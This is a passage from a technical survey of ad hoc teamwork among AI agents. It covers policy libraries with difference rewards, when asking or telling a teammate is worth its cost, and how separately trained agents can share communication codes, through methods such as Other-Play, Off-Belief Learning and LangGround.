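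action = the a that maximises [max over i of Qᵢ(s, a)]

Qᵢ(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and then following policy i. These estimates are for play with the old teammates, so they can be wrong when the teammates change.

Suppose a grid holds five red, five orange and five yellow items, each worth 1 point. Policy 1 learned to collect red items because its old teammate collected orange and yellow. Policy 2 learned to collect orange items because its old teammate collected red and yellow. The new teammate collects only yellow, so the agent should switch to policy 2 once the red items are gone. But if we ignore discounting, both policies predict 10 more points for the team, because policy 1's prediction is still based on its old teammate, which would collect the orange items.

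GPAT avoids this by valuing each policy with a "difference reward", the team's reward minus what the team would have received on average if the agent had acted at random. This roughly measures the agent's contribution. With the red items gone, the agent would contribute about 0 under policy 1 and about 5 under policy 2, so it switches to policy 2.

The table shows returns as a percentage of those earned by an agent trained with the new team. The "single policy" was trained with both past teams. The "best library policy" is the one that did best with the new team, so this result assumes the agent has already identified the right match. Nigam and colleagues use this policy to represent PLASTIC. The "equal mixture" gives every library policy the same weight.

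| Task | GPAT | Single policy | Best library policy | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, half of the learned skills useful | 95.9% | 74.2% | 79.6% | 57.5% |
| Foraging, all of the learned skills useful | 94.5% | 81.5% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| Foraging, none of the learned skills useful | 69.7% | 81.2% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Predator-prey | 86.5% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 61.6% |
| Overcooked | 35.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

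GPAT scored highest whenever the agent could combine skills from its library. In Overcooked, for example, one policy had learned to add tomatoes to the pot and the other to add onions, and the new teammate left both jobs to the agent. Even there, GPAT scored little more than a third of the possible maximum. When the new teammate left only yellow items, which neither policy had learned to collect, GPAT scored lowest.

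Difference rewards accounted for part of GPAT's success. Removing them lowered its score from 95.9% to 87.4% in the first foraging test and from 94.5% to 82.0% in the second, but raised it from 69.7% to 76.7% in the third.

These results are evidence against following one past team's policy throughout a task, even when the agent has identified the closest match. They are weaker evidence against modelling in general, because the agent could see the full state and the new teammates had simple, fixed preferences. They also do not test whether memory helps. In foraging and predator-prey, the single policy was a network without memory, and it had trained with only two teams.

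GPAT is also not guaranteed to do at least as well as the best policy in its library, because a new teammate changes the outcomes of the agent's actions. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, proposes to address this by making the values depend on a vector that describes the teammate. The agent would infer this vector during play, which would reintroduce an explicit teammate model.

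### Removing predictions from a planner

If an agent uses a planner, researchers can switch off its teammate model and leave everything else in place. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) did this in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home where an agent helps a computer-controlled person with chores such as making breakfast and setting up a desk. The agent planned by logical reasoning and predicted the person's next few actions with small decision trees, initially learned from 1,000 examples of behaviour. A language model suggested which chore would come next so that the agent could prepare for it.

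The researchers ran 100 daily routines with and without each component. For each routine, they divided the number of steps taken by the number the full system needed, then averaged these ratios. The full system took 26.8 steps on average.

| System | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without predictions of the person's actions | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Without anticipating the next chore | 1.3 | 1.2 |
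| Without either | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without predictions, the team needed about 10% more steps on average. Failing to anticipate the next chore added about three times as many extra steps. In one example routine, the team took 28 steps with predictions and 34 without, an increase of 21%, which is about twice the average.

The loss came largely from duplicated work. In the longer version of that routine, the agent repeatedly went for the same object as the person, including a cupcake, a candy bar and some cutlets. A planner that makes no predictions can do little to avoid this, whereas a recurrent agent might learn from reward to leave those objects alone. The study did not include a recurrent agent, so the 10% measures how much a teammate model helps this planner, not how much better an explicit model is than a learned memory.

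## When is it worth telling or asking a teammate something?

The household agent that kept going for the same cupcake as its partner could have asked what the partner was about to fetch, or announced its own choice. But talking takes effort and distracts agents from their tasks. *GOMA* (2024) cites earlier work showing that too much communication can make a team perform worse. The agent therefore has to weigh the benefit of a message against the effort and distraction it causes.

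*The Collaboration Gap* notes that earlier research on ad hoc teamwork often gave teammates either no direct communication channel or a very restrictive protocol they all knew. Most of the experiments below use such a protocol, so the agent only has to decide whether to send a message and which one to send.

### Telling teammates which arm to pull

In *Communicating with Unknown Teammates*, Barrett, Agmon and colleagues (2014) study telling a teammate something with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice named after slot machines. Their basic version has two arms. Pulling an arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability specific to that arm, and 0 otherwise. The arms could represent two routes for robots carrying supplies after a disaster.

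The ad hoc agent joins n teammates for R rounds. In each round, all the agents first send messages and then each pulls an arm. The team tries to maximise its total payoff minus the cost of its messages. An agent can broadcast one message of each kind per round:

- an observation, which reports the arm it last pulled and the payoff;
- a mean, which reports its average payoff from one arm and how often it has pulled that arm;
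- a suggestion to pull a particular arm.

Barrett and colleagues assume that the teammates share everything they observe with each other and also use whatever the ad hoc agent tells them. "Greedy" teammates pull the arm with the highest average payoff so far. "ε-greedy" teammates do the same, except that with probability ε they pull a random arm. UCB teammates add a bonus to the averages of arms they have rarely tried, scaled by a constant c, as in the earlier tree search formula.

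The agent's choice of message can affect which arm its teammates pull. Suppose arm 1 pays with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.8. Three greedy teammates have seen arm 1 pay three times out of five and arm 2 pay once out of three, so they pull arm 1. The ad hoc agent has seen arm 2 pay eight times out of ten. If it reports only its latest success, the team's record for arm 2 becomes two out of four, or 0.50, which is still below arm 1's 0.60, so nobody switches. If it reports its mean over all ten pulls, the record becomes nine out of 13, or 0.69, and all three switch.

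If the teammates would otherwise have stayed with arm 1, the switch gains 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 per round. A message that reduces the reward by 2 is worth sending with ten rounds left, when the switch gains about 9, but not with two rounds left, when it gains 1.8. The agent may even have a reason to pull the worse arm itself, to get evidence of that arm's poor payoff to share with its teammates.

Barrett and colleagues prove that, under four sets of assumptions, the agent can plan its pulls and messages in polynomial time, meaning the computation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds and teammates.

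| What the agent knows about its teammates | Arms' payoffs | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact behaviour, which may be partly random | Known | Optimal |
| They follow one of a few fully predictable behaviours | Known | Optimal |
| They are ε-greedy or UCB, with unknown ε or c | Known | As close to optimal as desired |
| They are ε-greedy or UCB, with unknown ε or c | Unknown | As close to optimal as desired |

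The proofs depend on the teammates pooling their knowledge. The agent then needs to track only the round, the phase, its latest suggestion, and how often each arm has been pulled and has produced a reward. It keeps these counts separately for the team's pulls, its own pulls and the pulls it has reported. This gives at most 6n⁴R¹³ states. If each teammate knew different things, the problem could become exponentially hard.

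Uncertainty about the teammates adds surprisingly little to what the agent must track. If the teammates could follow either of two predictable behaviours, the number of states triples, because the agent can believe that both are possible, only the first or only the second. To estimate ε, the agent counts the greedy and the random pulls. To estimate c, it needs only the lowest and highest values that still fit, because each pull rules out the values on one side of a threshold. The agent must be able to observe its teammates' pulls and their results to do any of this.

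However, the polynomial limit is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ states with seven teammates and ten rounds. Barrett and colleagues therefore used POMCP in their experiments, the sampling planner mentioned earlier, which is not guaranteed to find the best plan in the time allowed. It simulates futures in which the teammates use ε-greedy or UCB and follow the latest suggestion with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1.

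### When telling helped

The main experiments had three arms, seven teammates and ten rounds, with 100 trials per setting. The ad hoc agent knew the arms' true payoffs. One baseline pulled the best arm and sent nothing, and another pulled it and always sent its last observation. The penalty for sending each kind of message varied at random between trials, up to 0.75 for a suggestion, 1.5 for an observation and 2.25 for a mean.

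With ε-greedy and UCB teammates, the planning agent earned significantly more than both baselines. Its advantage shrank as message costs rose, and it stopped sending messages when they cost too much. Results were similar when the agent already knew which kind of teammate it had. So in this task the agent gained little from identifying its teammates, much less than it gained from judging when to send a message.

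Barrett and colleagues then used student-written teammates, as in the pursuit tests. These programs did not always share what they saw, although the agent's model assumed they would. They also found the best arm quickly without help, so all the agents did about equally well with them. To make communication more useful, the researchers secretly made the best arm pay less often for the teammates in the first five rounds.

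The planning agent helped these misled teams even though its model of them was wrong. Communication was more useful in longer games because the team had more time to benefit. It was less useful with more arms because it was harder to persuade teammates to choose the right one. In a larger team, other agents' messages were more likely to outweigh the ad hoc agent's, but the team gained more if the ad hoc agent convinced it.

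These results come from a setting that favours telling, since the agent knew the right answer and its teammates had seen misleading evidence. Planning with communication again did best in a further test where the agent also had to learn the payoffs. But the researchers cut message costs to about a twentieth of their usual level for that test, and the two baselines that pulled arms themselves chose them by a simple ε-greedy rule. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore have come from exploring the arms better.

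*Coordinated Versus Decentralized Exploration* (Chakraborty, Chua and colleagues, 2017) extends the bandit problem to several ad hoc agents that each decide when a message is worth what the team gives up to send it. In the experiments, the team's performance quickly approached that of a central controller that knew every reward.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a teammate is heading for A with probability 0.6 and for B with probability 0.4, and a wrong guess wastes five steps. Without asking, the agent should guess A, which wastes 0.4 × 5 = 2 steps on average. A truthful answer saves those two steps, so if asking takes one step, the agent still saves one step on average. If the agent were 90% sure of A, the answer would save only half a step on average, and the question would not be worth asking. With these numbers, the agent should ask only if it is less than 80% sure of its best guess.

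Asking a teammate about its goal doesn't help if the teammate's movements will reveal the goal before the agent has to choose, because the agent can wait without losing anything.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule for questions to people. The net value of a question is

[sum over answers y of P(y) × best expected payoff after y] − best expected payoff now − c

where P(y) is the probability of hearing answer y and c is the cost of the question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs, and repeats this until no question has a positive net value. It then acts.

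The rule depends on both the stakes and the agent's uncertainty. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the same quantity, which it calls expected regret, to predict when people will ask for clarification. On this account, uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. If an agent is evenly split between two goals and a wrong guess wastes only one step, it should not use a step to ask, because the answer would save only half a step on average.

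Evaluating questions one at a time can make an agent stop asking too early. Suppose two workers each independently go east or west with equal probability, and the agent must prepare either for both to be on the same side or for them to be on different sides. The right choice earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. Learning where one worker is going leaves the odds even, so asking about only one worker doesn't raise the expected payoff. Learning where both are going raises it from 5 to 10, but an agent that follows the rule above would never ask the first question.

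How much effort a wrong guess wastes also depends on whether and when someone corrects it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant compares asking first with acting and perhaps being corrected by the user. If the teammate in the first example would correct a wrong guess after two wasted steps instead of five, guessing would waste 0.8 steps on average, less than the one step needed to ask.

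A question can also burden other people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human's attention. If an agent keeps searching for missing information itself, the human is free to help with another task, but each failed search slightly lowers the chance that the next will succeed. The agent can also keep working while it waits for a reply, so the delay is not always wasted.

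When these costs are hard to write down, an agent can learn when to ask. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), several agents work on separate copies of the same task, and a "gate" approves or denies each request one agent makes to another. An agent whose request is denied carries on alone and can ask again later.

### Fetching the right tool

*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke et al., 2020) studies when to ask a teammate questions, using a task modelled on a robot that fetches instruments for a physician. A worker walks across a grid to one of several workstations, each needing a different tool. The ad hoc agent, called the fetcher, must bring the right tool from a toolbox to that station, but it does not know where the worker is going and can carry only one tool at a time.

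The fetcher can ask "What is your goal?" or "Is your goal one of these stations?" The fetcher uses up its turn to ask, and the worker uses up its turn to answer. Mirsky and colleagues assume that both agents can see the whole grid, that nothing happens by chance, and that the worker takes a shortest route to a fixed goal and always tells the truth.

For any two stations, a question is useful only while two conditions hold. First, the worker's route so far might still lead to either station. Mirsky and colleagues use the worst case, the longest stretch that shortest routes to both stations can share. Second, the fetcher has reached the point where its next action depends on the answer. Before it gets to the toolbox, it would walk the same way whatever the worker said.

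Their running example has three stations and a toolbox six steps from the fetcher.

| Stations to tell apart | Worker's routes can coincide until | Fetcher must choose from | Useful time to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | step 9 | step 6 | steps 6 to 9 |
| 1 and 3 | step 3 | step 6 | never |
| 2 and 3 | step 5 | step 6 | never |

The critical querying point is the first step at which asking a question is useful. At that point, the fetcher should walk to the toolbox and, if the worker could still be going to station 1 or station 2, ask about one of them. It should never ask "Is your goal station 3?", because the worker's movements always show that in time.

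For a question about a set of stations, the algorithm considers every pair of stations that the answer would separate. It sets a period for asking that starts at the earliest step when the fetcher must choose between any such pair and ends at the latest step when any such pair could still be ambiguous. These two steps can come from different pairs, which can make the algorithm ask too early. Suppose the fetcher must choose between stations 1 and 2 at step 6, but the worker's route separates them by step 4. The fetcher must choose between stations 1 and 3 at step 10, and the worker may keep them ambiguous until step 12. The algorithm would ask about station 1 at step 6, although the answer cannot affect the fetcher's actions before step 10 and the worker might reveal it by then. This problem does not arise in the tool-fetching task, where the fetcher makes every such choice at the toolbox.

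Mirsky and colleagues checked the running example by going through every shortest route the worker could take. For stations 1 and 2, asking at step 6 gave the lowest average cost. Asking earlier was sometimes unnecessary because the worker's route then revealed its goal, and asking later could leave the fetcher waiting at the toolbox. Never asking had a lower cost when the worker revealed its goal early, but a much higher cost in the worst case.

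They then tested the method on 100 random 50-by-50 grids, each with 400 stations. The fetcher could ask only yes-or-no questions, each about whether the goal was in one half of the stations that were still possible. Some baselines never asked and relied on Bayesian inference from the worker's movements. The others started asking either at the beginning or at a random moment, and asked either one question or as many as they needed to learn the goal.

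The fetcher did best when it waited until it reached the toolbox and then asked until it was certain. It took 3.65 more steps than a fetcher that knew the goal from the start, compared with 7.25 for the best alternative that ignored the critical querying point. Narrowing 400 stations to one takes eight or nine yes-or-no questions. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the worker's movements rule out stations first. For example, a worker that has been walking down the grid cannot be going to a station above it.

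The difference was statistically significant, but it was only 3.6 steps, or about 5%, in a task that took at least 65 steps on average. The difference also depends on which questions the fetcher may ask. Mirsky and colleagues left out "What is your goal?" because one answer would always settle the matter. If asking it took one step, like the other questions, a fetcher that asked it at the start would lose only that step. Timing therefore matters most when a full answer is unavailable or takes many steps to get.

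They conjecture that their strategy is optimal for such questions when every goal is equally likely, but not necessarily otherwise. For example, if the worker went to one station 95% of the time, guessing could be better.

### The Expected Divergence Point

The worst case can be misleading, because the worker may be very unlikely to take the one route that hides its goal. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) uses an average instead. Its Expected Divergence Point (EDP) measures how similar two policies are by the average time a teammate following one keeps acting consistently with the other.

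We can work this out by hand on a small grid. Station B is two squares east of the worker, and station A is two squares north of B. The worker takes a shortest route to its station and stays there. When either of two directions would keep it on a shortest route, it chooses each with probability 0.5.

Let D(s) be the expected number of the move, counting from square s, that first reveals that a worker following policy π₁ is not following policy π₂. Then

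D(s) = 1 + sum over moves a that both policies allow of π₁(a | s) × D(s′)

where s′ is the square that move a leads to. The 1 counts the next move, and the sum adds the further moves needed if that move fits both policies.

D is easiest to calculate backwards from B's square. A worker standing there reveals its goal with its next move, because it stays if the goal is B and goes north if the goal is A, so D is 1 for both goals. One square west of B, a worker heading for A goes north half the time, which reveals its goal, and east to B's square half the time, so D = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A worker heading for B always goes east, so D = 1 + 1 = 2. The same calculation for the starting square completes the table.

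| Worker's position | Worker is heading for A | Worker is heading for B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting square | 1.75 | 3 |
| One square east | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two squares east | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ because only a worker heading for A can reveal its goal early. The worst-case measure has a single value for the pair, two shared moves, so it does not show this difference.

Now suppose the fetcher is one step from the toolbox and both stations are equally likely. If it asks at once, it always spends one step on the question. If it walks to the toolbox first, the worker will go north with probability 0.25, which reveals that its goal is A and makes the question unnecessary. Waiting therefore reduces the expected time spent asking from 1 step to 0.75.

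If the worker instead goes east, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. Waiting at the toolbox until the goal becomes clear would take the fetcher 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.83 steps on average. Asking takes one step, so the fetcher should ask. If asking took two steps, waiting would be better. The worst-case rule would have the fetcher ask in both cases, because the rule depends only on whether the worker's moves could still leave its goal unclear, not on how long they are likely to do so.

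Macke and colleagues built a planning algorithm that compares what the agent can expect to learn by watching with what it could learn by asking a query, which carries a penalty. The algorithm then determines which query to ask and plans accordingly. They report that it was effective in a series of increasingly general versions of the problem.

Unlike the worst-case rule, the average depends on knowing how the worker chooses between equally short routes. If a worker heading for A preferred to go east first, the values in the table's first column would be too low, and the fetcher would overestimate how much it would learn from watching.

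### Asking about actions instead of goals

An unfamiliar teammate may have no goal it can name. In *The Role of Models and Communication in the Ad Hoc Multiagent Team*, Sarratt and Jhala (2015) therefore propose asking what the teammate would do in a particular situation, since every agent must choose actions, however it plans. In their example, two rescue robots, Tom and Mary, are in a room with two exits, one with a shut door and the other blocked by a desk. Tom can only open doors, while Mary can also move the desk, and neither knows what the other can do. If both try the same thing, they collide and fail.

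Before opening the door, Tom needs to know only whether Mary is about to open it too. If she is going to move the desk instead, his plan works. A robot could also ask about a whole class of situations, such as what Mary does whenever she finds a closed door, but the answer might be long and full of conditions. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that an agent ask only about situations that come up in its own planning, because no other answer could change its next action.

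*Policy Communication for Coordination with Unknown Teammates* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2016) turns the idea into an algorithm. For each possible answer, the agent works out how much its best plan would be worth. It averages these values, weighting each by how likely it currently thinks that answer is, and subtracts the value of its present plan. The agent queries its teammate when the difference is greater than the cost of communicating.

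Questions about distant situations tend to be worth less, because those situations may never arise. If an answer would save five steps at a junction that the team has a one-in-ten chance of reaching, it saves half a step on average.

An agent may consider thousands of situations, so recalculating the whole plan for each question would take too long. A change in the teammate's predicted action in one situation affects only the values of the situations leading up to it, so the algorithm updates just those values. With S situations and A actions, this reduces the work for all questions from order A²S³ to order A²S for a given planning depth.

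They tested it in a maze where two agents had to catch one of four prey by entering its square together. The teammate chose a target at random, moved randomly on 10% of its turns, and sometimes switched targets. One version of the ad hoc agent had no prior knowledge of its teammate and learned by counting the teammate's actions in each situation. This agent asked fewer questions over 100 successive trials, though the trend was weak (correlation −0.336). Its questions clustered around the start of the maze and at junctions, where even a familiar teammate might go either way. Questions were also valuable just before a capture, when one wrong move would let the prey escape.

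The agent asked fewer questions when the penalty for asking was higher, as intended. However, Sarratt and Jhala measured success by the agent's own estimate of its expected reward, and did not report whether teams that asked questions caught the prey sooner. On average, answers cannot lower this estimate, because the agent changes its plan only when it expects to gain. The estimate could therefore rise even if the answers didn't help the team. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals made the collaboration seem to go better but did not improve the team's performance.

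### Can the agent rely on the answer?

All these methods assume that answers are correct. In the earlier example with goals A and B, suppose instead that the answer is right with probability r, whichever goal is true. An agent that follows the answer wastes 5 × (1 − r) steps on average, compared with 2 if it guesses A without asking.

| Chance that the answer is right | Steps saved by following it | After paying one step to ask |
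|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −1.5 |

An error rate of one in five is enough to make the question pointless. An agent that knew how reliable its teammate was could ignore bad answers or not ask at all, but one that takes every answer as true would follow the bad ones and do worse than if it had guessed.

A shared objective gives teammates a good reason to be honest, because a worker that names the wrong station gets the wrong tool. This reason is weaker if the worker also has private goals. For example, a worker with a bonus for finishing first might claim to need its tool urgently when another job matters more to the team.

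A more immediate problem is whether teammates understand the messages at all. In a RoboCup "drop-in" competition, which put robots from different research groups in the same football team, players could send standard messages such as "want to play defense" and "I am lost". According to Sarratt and Jhala, some groups' players ignored most or all of the messages they received. If teammates ignore a message, the effort of sending it is wasted. The bandit planner allows for teammates that disregard suggestions, but it assumes that they take in any observation or average it sends. *Collaboration in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Grizou, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) goes further and treats the communication protocol itself as unknown, along with the task and each agent's role.

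Asking about hypothetical situations demands even more of the teammate. It must work out what it would do in a situation without believing it is in one, and then describe the action in terms the questioner understands. A program that only reacts to what its sensors detect may be unable to do this, even if it is an excellent teammate.

Even an honest and capable teammate may not know what it will do later. In Sarratt and Jhala's work, the agent asks what its teammate would "currently" do, because the teammate's plans may change before the situation arises. In their maze, a teammate with four equally distant prey switches target with probability 0.05 at each step. If the distances stayed equal, it would have only a 60% chance of keeping the same target for ten steps. This is another reason to delay a question until the agent needs the answer. The problem doesn't arise in the tool-fetching task,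 because the worker's goal never changes.

The teammate's plan may also depend on the agent asking. Mary might plan to open the closed door only if she thinks Tom can't. If Tom asks, she could truthfully answer "I will open it", but then see him open another door and leave this one to him. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that she state the condition as well as the action, but Tom would then need a way to represent her beliefs about him.

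People may also make questions unnecessary by adjusting their own behaviour. Mirsky and colleagues assume that the worker ignores the fetcher when it chooses a route. Suriadinata (2021), in *Human Behavior in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, designed a study of the tool-fetching task that measures whether people take a shortest path and how "legible" their path is, meaning how clearly it shows where they are going. On the small grid above, a worker heading for A could always go north first without lengthening its route. If the fetcher knew the worker was doing this, it would always know the goal after one move, since a move east could only mean B, and it would have nothing left to ask.

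## Can strangers understand messages that agents learned in training?

Most of the methods in the previous section assume that teammates already agree on what each message means. Agents that train together can instead invent their own code. They may communicate perfectly with each other, but a stranger has had no chance to learn the code.

### How agents invent a code

Two methods from 2016, DIAL and CommNet, let neural networks learn to communicate while learning a task. *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016) describes how agents using DIAL (Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning) solve puzzles by sending each other one-bit messages. Training works by small adjustments, which a message of 0 or 1 doesn't allow, so the sender transmits a continuous number during training. The algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower number would have reduced the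 receiver's error and adjusts the sender's network accordingly. After training, the sender rounds its number to 0 or 1. CommNet's messages remain vectors of continuous numbers after training, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026).

Nothing in this process determines what 0 or 1 will mean. Suppose a sender sees a light that is equally likely to be red or blue and sends one bit to a receiver, which must name the colour. One pair of agents learns to use 0 for red and 1 for blue, while another pair, trained separately, learns the opposite.

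| | Receiver from pair 1 | Receiver from pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender from pair 1** | 100% correct | 0% correct |
| **Sender from pair 2** | 0% correct | 100% correct |

If training is equally likely to produce either code for two signals and two meanings, agents from different pairs will interpret each other's signals correctly 50% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. With ten signals and ten meanings, there are 3,628,800 equally good codes, and agents from different pairs will be correct only 10% of the time on average.

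In the simple case, a receiver that learns whether it was right can correct its interpretation after one round, because a mistake shows that the sender uses the opposite code. This is the type inference described earlier, applied to codes. It takes longer with ten signals, and it can't help the receiver interpret the first message.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with separately trained partners from the first meeting. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues point out in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) that the partners usually come from separate runs of the same training algorithm. The designer can therefore choose how both partners learn, which isn't possible with true strangers. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026)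 describes a harder test that pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

### Other-Play: relabelling the partner's signals

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes arbitrary codes useless during training. In each episode, it randomly relabels one partner's signals, for example by swapping 0 and 1. Training then looks for the pair of policies that maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

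where π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies, φ(π₂) is the second policy after relabelling, and J is the expected return.

In the lights example, either code now works only half the time. Suppose the sender can also walk over and point to the right answer, which always works but reduces the reward from 1 to 0.7.

| | Return in ordinary training | Return with relabelled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | 1.0 | 0.5 |
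| Pointing | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Agents trained in the ordinary way learn a code, which scores 1.0 with their original partner but averages 0.5 with a partner from another training run. Agents trained with Other-Play learn to point instead, which scores 0.7 with either partner. If the sender had no option like pointing, Other-Play agents could score no more than 0.5, because the method discourages arbitrary conventions without supplying a better way to communicate.

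The designer must also specify which labels are interchangeable. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, but the ranks are not, because every stack starts with a 1. Other-Play therefore discourages the convention mentioned earlier, in which "red" or "yellow" means that the newest card is playable, but not one in which "3" means the same thing. Two training runs could still produce different rank conventions.

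### Off-Belief Learning: starting from what a hint literally means

A Hanabi hint has a literal meaning, fixed by the rules, and may also have a conventional one. Each colour has ten cards: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. At the start of the game, only the 1s are playable. If a teammate tells a player that one of her cards is red, the card has a 3 in 10 chance of being playable based on the literal meaning alone, ignoring the cards she can see. If the team has agreed to give colour hints only about playable cards, the card is certain to be playable. A player who relied on this convention with a partner who gave colour hints at random would lose a life 70% of the time.

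*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that actions in Hanabi serve both the task and communication, so plays and discards also carry information.

Skilled human Hanabi players depend heavily on conventional meanings. In over 100,000 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected from the website hanab.live, players knew on average only 44% of the colour and rank information about the cards they played. This is an average of 0.88 out of two attributes per card, so players knew neither attribute for at least 12% of the cards they played. Some of these plays may have been gambles, but teams averaged 23.4 points out of 25 in the sample of games that the researchers released, a score that would be hard to achieve by guessing.

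Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, stops agents from reading learned conventions into actions. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, such as one that acts at random. A random partner would be no more likely to say "red" about a playable red card than about any other red card, so the agent's estimate of the chance that the card is playable stays at 3 in 10, and the colour convention can't develop. Agents can still learn to give and act on the hint "1" at the start of the game, because it literally identifies a playable card.

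On its own, this rule excludes many reasonable inferences. A partner that gives hints for a reason is more informative than a random one, so the method can be repeated in levels. A second-level agent interprets actions as if a first-level agent had chosen them, a third-level agent assumes a second-level partner, and so on. Each level responds to a fixed policy below it, so separate training runs tend to arrive at similar conventions. The approach assumes that a stranger's conventions also developed from the literal meanings, and it offers no way to learn an arbitrary convention that a group invented.

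### Signals that are not interchangeable

Work on zero-shot emergent communication uses unequal message penalties to help strangers agree on a code. Suppose the light is red 70% of the time and a correct answer earns 1. The sender can stay silent with no penalty or beep for a penalty of 0.1.

| Code | Average return |
|---|---|
| Silence for red, beep for blue | 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97 |
| Beep for red, silence for blue | 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93 |

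Two pairs that each find the best code will now choose the same one. This requires both differences, because the two codes would each earn 0.95 if the colours were equally common, and 1 if both signals were free. The partners must also have trained with similar costs and frequencies, since a pair trained where blue was more common would learn the opposite code. Finally, training must reliably find the better code, even though the other earns only 0.04 less.

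A signal can also resemble what it stands for. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained agents to communicate by drawing. The sender sees a picture and draws a set of straight lines, and the receiver chooses the matching picture from ten candidates. The two agents see different examples of the same category, such as two handwritten 7s, so the sender has to convey the category rather than copy the picture.

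Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size and tested every group's senders with every other group's receivers. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Pictures | Success with strangers, groups of one | Success with strangers, largest groups | Success within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) | 95% |
| Small colour photographs | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) | 60% |

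An agent in a group of one draws for itself, so it can use any private code, but in a large group each drawing has to work for many receivers that have learned separately. Kim found that drawings from larger groups looked more like sketches optimised purely for resemblance to the picture. The agents whose drawings were closest to those sketches also tended to communicate best with strangers. Success with strangers rose much more slowly when many senders shared one receiver, or many receivers shared one sender, than when both sides varied.

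However, all the groups had the same kind of network and learned from the same pictures, and even the largest groups' drawings remained highly abstract to the human eye. The results show that separately trained copies of one design can understand each other, but they give little evidence about whether people could understand them. Drawing also suits messages about visible objects better than messages such as "I will wait until you have finished".

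The environment can provide common reference points too. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), encourages agents to attend to the same prominent objects while they act, much as people follow each other's gaze. They report that this consistently improved coordination with unknown partners, and that it complements and outperforms methods that only discourage arbitrary conventions.

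### Learning an existing code from recordings

The remedies so far change how both partners train, so they cannot be used when the teammates already have a code. Cope and McBurney (2024) instead have a newcomer learn a community's code from recorded interactions.

In the example of the lights, the newcomer can identify the code from one recorded round in which the sender transmits 1 and the receiver correctly answers "red". With ten signals and ten meanings, it needs to see nine different signals in use and can work out the last by elimination. It could then imitate the community's members, or learn to translate between their code and one it already knows.

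This approach lets the community keep a completely arbitrary code, but it requires recordings of the right community with enough context to work out what the signals mean. If a rare signal such as "danger" never appears in the recordings, the newcomer will not understand it.

### LangGround: tying messages to English

Many potential teammates already understand human language. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangGround, which trains agents to send messages close to what an English speaker would say in the same situation.

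They first had agents controlled by a language model perform the task and write to each other in English. They stored each message with the observation and action that went with it, then converted the message into a vector using a model that gives similar sentences similar vectors. Next they trained a separate set of agents by reinforcement learning to send messages that are also vectors, each with 256 numbers. Training minimises

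L = L_RL + λ × sum of [1 − cos(c, c_ref)]

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, c is the agent's message, and c_ref is the vector of the English message recorded for the same observation and action. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The first term trains the agent to send messages that help the team, while the second pushes those messages towards English, and λ sets the balance between them. To talk to an English-speaking teammate, the agent finds the recorded sentence whose vector is closest to its own message.

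In their main tests, Li and colleagues paired two trained agents with one language-model agent that had not trained with them, and ran 24 episodes for each kind of team. In two predator-prey tasks, the agents searched a grid for a stationary prey and could see either a short distance or only their own square. In a search-and-rescue task, they had to find and defuse bombs. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

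| Team | Predator-prey, short view | Predator-prey, own square only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Three language-model agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and one language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two agents with ungrounded messages and one language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents and one language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

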